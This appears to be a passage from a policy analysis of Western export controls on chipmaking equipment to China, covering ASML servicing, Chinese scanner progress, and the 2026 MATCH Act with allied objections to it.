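The Commission hoped that machines would become harder to repair, but ASML still maintains its scanners in China. The scanners need specialized maintenance about every six months, according to the American Enterprise Institute. News reports in 2025 said that ASML's repair centre in Beijing was undergoing a major upgrade. The company also asked BIS for licences to send American items to its Chinese repair subsidiaries and two restricted chipmakers. BIS had approved none of the applications that the House committee reviewed, but most of what ASML sends to China comes from the Netherlands and needs no American permission.

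Supporters of tighter rules see this as the most promising gap to close. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that China's immersion scanners would deteriorate significantly within a year without ASML's help, but might last 30 years with regular maintenance. It presents no data of its own on how quickly the scanners would deteriorate, and relies on an unnamed expert for the six-month interval.

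A ban on servicing would probably reduce China's output, but nobody has published good evidence on how fast. Fujian Jinhua's collapse in 2019 is limited evidence of a ban's effect, because that company lost its engineers while it was still installing its machines, whereas SMIC has had years to learn how to run its own. SMIC can also take parts from one scanner to repair another.

The Commission saw that repairs mattered, but its plan would have left this gap open too.

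### German lenses in a Chinese scanner

China is now building immersion scanners too. In July 2026 Reuters identified the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023. It had taken in teams from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment and a newer company, Yuliangsheng. Aishengna planned to make about five scanners in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory-chip maker CXMT. ASML makes 130 a year, according to Tom's Hardware. Even in 2027, China would make fewer than a quarter as many immersion scanners as it bought from ASML in 2024.

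The Chinese machines still need testing. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase pointed out that building a handful of them is different from building scanners that print thousands of wafers accurately, quickly and without breaking down. The Chinese machines' immediate value is that they would give Chinese chipmakers a fallback if the Dutch stopped servicing ASML's machines.

They may also depend on foreign parts. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the machine Yuliangsheng helped to develop uses projection lenses from Zeiss, ASML's German supplier. Zeiss states that it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If so, the lenses must have come indirectly, perhaps from an ASML scanner. The Financial Times relied on unnamed sources, so its report needs confirmation. If it is true, the supply of lenses may limit how many such machines China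 can build until it learns to make its own lenses.

The Commission's list of components left out immersion lenses, although the Commission wanted to deny China the scanners that contain them. Of the gaps in the list, this one matters most today.

### An EUV prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that China had built a prototype EUV machine. Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing the technology, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). No Chinese factory is known to have used it to make chips for sale. CNAS expects a commercial machine in 2030 at the earliest.

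The light source is one indication of how far China is from a production EUV machine. A Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a 15-watt source and claimed that 90% of it was of Chinese origin (Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). ASML needed about 250 watts before chipmakers could use its machines for volume production. Power largely determines how fast a scanner can expose wafers, so a machine with the Chinese source would work at roughly a sixteenth of the speed of one with a 250-watt source. Li estimates that the Chinese source is three to five years from mass production.

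Langdao Silex's source is one of several Chinese efforts, and others may be further along. But a light source is only one part of a lithography machine. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* notes that ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers and that each of its EUV scanners has more than 100,000 components. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, found China well behind ASML in October 2026.

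### Who paid for the controls?

American toolmakers lost some customers. In 2024, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research sold $786 million of goods to Chinese companies that were on an American restricted list at the time, 56% less than in 2022. ASML sold $2.98 billion to such companies in 2024 and Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion. Their combined sales to these companies were more than three times as high as in 2022. The committee takes this as proof that American controls put American firms at a disadvantage.

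The comparison changes if it includes companies that Washington listed later. In 2024 ASML and Tokyo Electron together earned 19% of their worldwide revenue from Chinese companies that were on a restricted list by February 2025. For two of the three American toolmakers the figure was 20%. American firms had moved to customers that Washington had not yet listed.

ASML's large sales are also a poor measure of lost American business, because no American company makes scanners. Tokyo Electron's sales are a better measure because the company sells many of the same kinds of machine as Applied Materials and Lam Research.

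Reinsch and his colleagues at CSIS, whose report Applied Materials helped fund, worry more about the coming years, when Chinese factories could switch to domestic machines and American toolmakers could lose the revenue that pays for their research. That prediction is compatible with the committee's figures, because the factories can stockpile foreign machines while they test domestic ones, then stop buying foreign ones.

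Chinese toolmakers have certainly grown. The House committee puts their share of the Chinese market at 14% in 2023, up from 6% in 2020.

### Did the controls work, leak or backfire?

The case that the controls worked is strongest for EUV, where a single company makes the machines and the Dutch government has refused every sale to China. China has no commercial EUV machine, SMIC has made no clear move past 7 nm, and its AI chips are few and inefficient. The Commission had little to do with this success, since its report appeared two years after the Dutch had stopped the only sale.

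Critics who think the controls leaked can point to the hundreds of immersion scanners in China and the 7 nm chips that SMIC makes with them. The American Enterprise Institute, CNAS and the House committee all take this view and want tighter rules, which bills in Congress would impose. But their best data cover machine purchases rather than chip output. The committee itself found that advanced capacity has grown slowly, which suggests that many of the scanners are making ordinary chips. SMIC's 7 nm output over the next year or two should help settle the question. A large rise would mean that the stockpile was the decisive gap in the controls, while continued shortages would suggest that yields, memory or other equipment matter more.

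The argument that the controls backfired depends on what Chinese toolmakers would have done without them. In a 2015 roadmap, written years before any of these controls, the Chinese government planned to have a domestic immersion machine by 2025 and an EUV machine by 2030. China reached low-volume production of immersion machines in 2026, slightly late. If the controls had greatly accelerated the work on lithography, China would probably be ahead of that schedule. But the schedule may have been unrealistic, and the controls may be the reason China came so close to meeting it.

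CNAS repeats the earlier reply that China was already set on self-sufficiency. Observers quoted in the Global Times say almost the same, that domestic substitution is irreversible whether Washington tightens its controls or relaxes them. These observers have good reason to discourage further controls, while CNAS has good reason to encourage them. Neither claim accounts for the chipmakers, which used to buy the best machine available and had little interest in helping a Chinese supplier improve. Huawei now invests in lithography suppliers and helps get their machines into factories, and SMIC is testing the machines. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at Bernstein, described Huawei's part to the Financial Times as a "project management role".

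The argument that the controls backfired by helping Chinese equipment makers is more convincing for etching and deposition than for lithography. Chinese companies already made etching and deposition machines in 2022, and the American rule gave them customers who could no longer buy from Lam Research or Applied Materials. The controls created the same demand for Chinese lithography machines, but Chinese companies still had much of the technology to invent, and they have so far made about five machines a year.

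## Should alignment be negotiated or imposed?

Chinese factories could keep buying advanced machines largely because Dutch and Japanese rules were looser than American ones. The Commission proposed to resolve such differences by meeting with both allies. American officials have held such talks since 2022, but they have also acted before the talks finished and claimed authority over machines built abroad. In early December 2026 Congress was close to going further with the MATCH Act, a bill that would give the allies a deadline and put their machines under American law if they missed it.

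### Pressure with a way out

By acting first in October 2022, the United States reached an understanding with the Netherlands and Japan within four months. But the American rule did not penalize allies that held back, and their 2023 rules did not cover ASML's older immersion scanners or many of Tokyo Electron's etchers.

In October 2023, BIS extended its controls to the older scanners by changing the *de minimis* rule. It cut the usual 25% threshold for American content to zero for these scanners if the buyer would use them to make advanced chips, so a single controlled American part was enough to require an American licence.

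BIS also exempted scanners from the zero threshold if the exporting country had put them on its own control list. The Dutch government could therefore regain the decision on each sale by controlling the machines itself, which it did in September 2024. Washington gave up that decision but gained a broader control, since the Dutch licence requirement covers every buyer in China and the American one had covered only advanced factories.

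In December 2024 BIS extended the direct product rule, which it had used against Huawei four years earlier, to many kinds of foreign-made chipmaking equipment bound for China. The new version applied if the maker had used American technology or software, or if the machine contained a chip made with them, as almost every modern machine does. A companion rule covered a wider range of goods for certain Chinese companies on the Entity List. But BIS exempted equipment exported from more than thirty countries, including the Netherlands and Japan.

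The rule most directly affected places without an exemption, such as South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia. Because the exemption depends on where a shipment starts, a Dutch or Japanese toolmaker could not avoid its own government's rules by shipping from a plant in Singapore. This partly made up for the limits of Dutch and Japanese law, which does not cover goods made abroad with those countries' technology. The rule also worked as a threat to the Netherlands and Japan, the two main allies, since BIS could end their exemption by editing a list. Both governments announced additions to their controls in January 2025. The timing is consistent with a bargain, but both had already been revising their lists, and none of the three governments has published an agreement.

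Under the measures of both 2023 and 2024, a government that passed a suitable rule of its own could keep American officials from regulating its exporters, which helps explain why the allies tolerated them. The drawback for Washington was that Dutch and Japanese officials still decided which Chinese customers to supply. The MATCH Act is mainly an attempt to make that decision for them.

### Which machines and factories the bill covers

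Senators Andy Kim, a Democrat, and Pete Ricketts, a Republican, announced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act on 2 April 2026 (Office of Senator Kim, *Senators Kim and Ricketts Introduce MATCH Act*, 2026). A companion bill entered the House the same day, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*.

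The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) makes a machine or component eligible for control if the United States can claim jurisdiction over it and no "country of concern" (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea) makes an adequate substitute. A substitute is adequate only if producers in those countries could meet 75% of the countries' combined demand, and chipmakers elsewhere would be at least as willing to buy it as the market leader's product. Chinese immersion scanners fall far short of this standard, even if Shanghai Aishengna achieves its plans for 2027.

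The Commission had asked for this kind of judgement about substitutes in its test for new controls, and then left it out of its own lithography proposal. The Senate version supplies it but fixes the answer at the date of enactment, so a Chinese breakthrough in 2029 would not by itself free a machine from control. Some equipment is on the list whatever officials conclude:

- all immersion scanners
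- cobalt deposition machines
- cryogenic etchers, which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures, chiefly for NAND
- tools for through-silicon vias, the vertical wires that connect stacked memory chips
- anything that already needs an American licence for all of China

An exporter would need a licence to send this equipment anywhere in China, and officials would have a policy of refusing it. Because there is no 16 nm threshold, even a factory making 28 nm chips could not get an immersion scanner. Congress would thus adopt the stricter reading of a point the Commission left ambiguous. Existing foreign-owned factories would be exempt from these countrywide controls, but a new Samsung plant in China would not be.

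A second set of controls covers all items the United States can restrict that are sent to targeted factories, including ordinary etchers and spare parts. According to the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), the main targets are SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. This includes all their facilities, whatever chips they make, which would close the gap that let SMIC equip a 28 nm factory next to a 7 nm one. The controls also cover Chinese toolmakers, a step the Commission never proposed.

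The Senate's definition also covers any company, wherever it is located, that has a joint venture or research agreement with one of these firms. Read literally, the definition could make a European laboratory a covered facility because it has a research agreement with Huawei. This is probably loose drafting rather than a plan to embargo European laboratories, but it helps explain why allied governments worry about the bill's breadth.

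The definition of servicing includes repair, calibration, training, software updates and remote troubleshooting. The Senate version would extend the licence requirement for American engineers to Dutch and Japanese engineers, with a policy of refusing applications. If ASML's scanners really need specialized maintenance every six months, this clause could affect SMIC's existing production more than any limit on new machines would.

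### What happens when time runs out

On the day the bill became law, the Commerce and State Departments would have to start urging the allies to adopt the same controls. They would list the machines and factories within 60 days and brief Congress on the talks within 90. By day 150, they would have to certify for each ally either that it had equivalent controls in force or that diplomacy had failed and further delay would undermine national security. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, for a government already taking concrete steps.

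If they certified that diplomacy had failed, the Commerce Department would have to claim authority over the ally's machines, require American licences to service them at the listed factories, and ban all exports under American jurisdiction from going to those factories. The bill extends that jurisdiction to any foreign product that has any American content or contains a chip presumably designed or made with American tools.

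Suppose SMIC orders an NXT:1980i from ASML for a 28 nm factory. ASML currently needs a Dutch licence, which Dutch officials may grant. If the Netherlands aligned its controls under the MATCH Act, they would refuse. If it did not, ASML would need an American licence to ship the machine, even directly from the Netherlands to China, and BIS would refuse. If ASML shipped it anyway, it would risk American penalties and the loss of its American parts supply.

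Essential American components give Washington a more practical means of enforcement. The Senate version lets the Commerce Department restrict what foreign toolmakers do with those components instead of controlling the finished machine. For example, the department could allow exports of a light source to ASML only for scanners that ASML would not sell to SMIC. American officials would then not need Dutch customs to stop a shipment.

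The House's version is slower than the Senate's but more automatic. The committee's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), allowed 240 days. In June, Representative Michael Baumgartner offered a revised version for the defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which kept that period. Under both House texts, American controls take effect unless officials certify that all the allies have aligned. Under the Senate text, they take effect only after officials certify that diplomacy has failed, which would make it easier for a reluctant administration to keep negotiating.

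Baumgartner's June text also has two concessions to the allies that the April one lacked. American officials would consult the allies when drawing up the lists, and could submit the certifications to Congress confidentially. An ally could then tighten its licensing without announcing it, much as the three governments kept their 2023 understanding unpublished. The June text does not name Huawei or Hua Hong, and it drops the clause on research agreements. It is at least as strict on immersion scanners. It uses a description from the American control list but omits one condition, apparently the limit on overlay, so that a toolmaker could not avoid the controls by selling a slightly less accurate machine.

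### A meeting or a deadline

Section 7 of the Commission's draft order and the MATCH Act share an aim, which is for the Netherlands and Japan to refuse China the machines that it cannot make for itself. The methods have little in common:

| Provision | Commission's Section 7 | Senate bill, April 2026 | House amendment, June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First duty | Host a meeting within 180 days | Begin talks at once | Begin talks at once |
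| Time for allies to align | No limit | 150 days, or up to 240 with an extension | 240 days, or up to 300 with an extension |
| Licensing policy for machines | Presumptive denial | Denial | Presumptive denial |
| Servicing | Not mentioned | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence |
| If an ally refuses | A report on its willingness | US controls, once officials certify that talks have failed | US controls by default |
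| Expiry | None | None | After five years |

The Commission wanted the President to find out what the allies would accept, whereas Congress would set the terms itself and leave diplomats to secure the allies' agreement. The Senate text calls a diplomatic agreement the "best and most sustainable path" and requires officials to assess positive incentives, but it provides none. The Commission did propose an incentive, a tax credit meant to bring Dutch and Japanese toolmakers new orders.

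A 150-day period is very short compared with how long these governments have taken before. After the January 2023 understanding, Japan took about 175 days to bring a rule into force and the Netherlands took about 215, even though their lists were much narrower and they had already agreed on them in outline. The House's 240-day period would have been long enough for both.

Legal powers are a harder problem. The Dutch government can add a machine to a control list by ministerial regulation. But the bill also calls for controls on everything sent to certain factories and on the work of service engineers, and Allen and Goldston found that Dutch law gives the government no general power over either. Parliament might have to pass a new law, and Dutch politicians are now competing to reject American demands. The bill accepts other measures with "the same practical effect", so Dutch officials might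 be able to comply by refusing licences for spare parts and technical information, if American officials judged that sufficient.

With a public countdown, Chinese chipmakers also know how long they have left to buy equipment. Under the Senate bill, officials who want an extension must report what they have done to prevent stockpiling, but the bill has no similar requirement for the original 150 days.

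### The American case for imposing it

Supporters argue that under partial alignment, American companies lose sales and China still gets the machines. FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group that favours a hard line on China, endorses the bill in *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), saying it "closes the allied gap". CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* likewise describes the aim as stopping China from buying through non-American suppliers, a practice that puts American producers at a disadvantage.

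Sales data from the House Select Committee on China support the commercial argument against Tokyo Electron more than against ASML. For ASML, supporters have to rely on the security argument that its machines print China's most advanced chips. John Moolenaar, the committee's chair, made that kind of argument when the bill passed its first vote, saying in the committee's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation* that the legislation would make it harder for the Chinese Communist Party to exploit gaps in the system.

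Supporters can also point to the record since 2022. The Netherlands controlled immersion scanners only after the United States had restricted its own companies, and it controlled the older models only after BIS had claimed authority over them. Negotiation alone had produced only an informal hold on EUV sales, and American officials had pressed hard for it. Neither ally appears to have moved far ahead of Washington in any case.

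But the same record shows that moderate pressure worked, which does not mean that an ultimatum would work better. In 2023 and 2024, Washington sought specific additions to a list. The MATCH Act would require two governments to give up their discretion over licences. Its purpose is also partly commercial, since the House text forbids any extension of the deadline that would harm American companies' technological lead over companies from allied countries. This clause invites the distrust that Bown warned of, because the Dutch can more easily say that Washington is protecting Applied Materials as well as national security.

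### The objections from Europe

Dutch ministers object mainly to the United States making export control decisions for the Netherlands. In Beijing on 25 November 2026, the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls and that he opposed unilateral measures with effects abroad. A week later the prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise". People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) reports both statements. The site belongs to the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, which has reason to publicise a quarrel between allies, but other outlets report the same Dutch position. Members of the Dutch parliament backed the government and some called for protective measures at European level, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese technology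 site's summary of reporting by the Taiwanese newspaper Digitimes.

Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, made a similar argument on 30 November, saying that allies have to settle export controls by negotiation and discussion, and that one of them should not impose controls on the rest. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese digest of foreign reports, quotes him and adds that the Dutch government considers the MATCH Act an unacceptable overreach of American jurisdiction.

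The legal dispute is over whether the United States can regulate another country's exports because they use American technology. The United States has long held that it can, and the December 2024 rule rests on that view. European governments generally hold that a sale from the Netherlands to China is a matter for Dutch and EU law. The EU has a blocking statute that forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign laws, currently American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. The statute is meant to protect those companies, but if the EU added the MATCH Act to it, ASML, which depends on American parts, would have to break either European or American law.

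ASML's own objection is partly financial. It expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk, while JPMorgan, cited by 葉, estimated that the bill could cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%. That is half of China's current share, so JPMorgan seems to assume either that ASML would keep some Chinese business or that other customers would buy some of the machines. Suppliers such as Zeiss and Trumpf would also lose orders if ASML did.

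The company also repeats Wennink's argument that a blockade would speed up China's development of its own machines. But China made most of its progress on immersion scanners while ASML was still selling it dozens a year, so continued sales evidently did not prevent that progress. A ban on servicing would probably influence Chinese customers' choices more, because a factory that cannot count on repairs has a reason to accept a worse machine from a domestic supplier that will repair it.

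Sovereignty is the Europeans' best argument. The Dutch say that they should decide for themselves, but for several years they have let scanners go to Chinese companies that could move them to more advanced production. To persuade Congress to leave the matter to them, they would need to show that their case-by-case licensing keeps the scanners out of that production, and they publish too little about their decisions for outsiders to check.

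### Japan and China

Japan has as much at stake as the Netherlands. Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon would face the same American licences, and the etchers and deposition machines on the Senate's list are closer to Japan's main business than to ASML's. METI said in 2024 that it wanted a level playing field, which suggests that Japan could accept much of the bill's list if the Dutch and Americans were bound by it too, but would have little reason to move first. A presumption of denial would be a larger change, since Japanese officials reportedly rejected one in 2023.

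Beijing attacked the plan in July, as soon as the Senate moved to put it in the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China's warning to the allies matters more than its complaint to Washington, because the regulation it adopted in 2024 allows it to restrict exports to a particular country. China could punish the Netherlands for aligning voluntarily, but if the United States imposed the controls, the Dutch could at least say that they had opposed them. A government that privately agreed with the American aim would therefore have a reason to object in public and let the deadline pass.

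### The defence bill in December 2026

The MATCH Act's best chance of becoming law is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026 the bill's Senate managers planned to include the MATCH Act along with two bills on AI chips, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, according to a news report reprinted in *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). In August three conservative groups urged House leaders to keep all three bills in the final version, and Semafor reported that the White House opposed the bills.

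On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for a group of chip export bills for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, which draws partly on Bloomberg, that the MATCH Act is one of the three bills and that Scott's approval was the last one needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to attach the three to the defense bill.

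According to Faisal, the compromise would give allies the Senate's 150 days but soften the terms on servicing. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, but would not face an outright ban. The size of this concession depends on how officials would review the applications. The Senate's original text also required a licence, but banned servicing in practice by requiring officials to refuse it. Even the House amendment, which sets no explicit policy of denial for servicing, would require officials to certify each year that they review servicing applications by the same standard as exports. If the final text keeps that requirement, ASML will have gained very little.

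On 5 December 2026 the bill was not yet law, but congressional leaders expected to publish the defence package within days and hold the final votes before the holiday recess. If the President signed it on 31 December, a 150-day deadline would fall on 30 May 2027 and a 240-day one on 28 August. The White House had told European officials only that the measure was Congress's initiative, according to a senior European official cited by 葉. A late change was still possible. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, had lobbied to remove another chip export measure, the Gain AI Act, from that year's defence bill.
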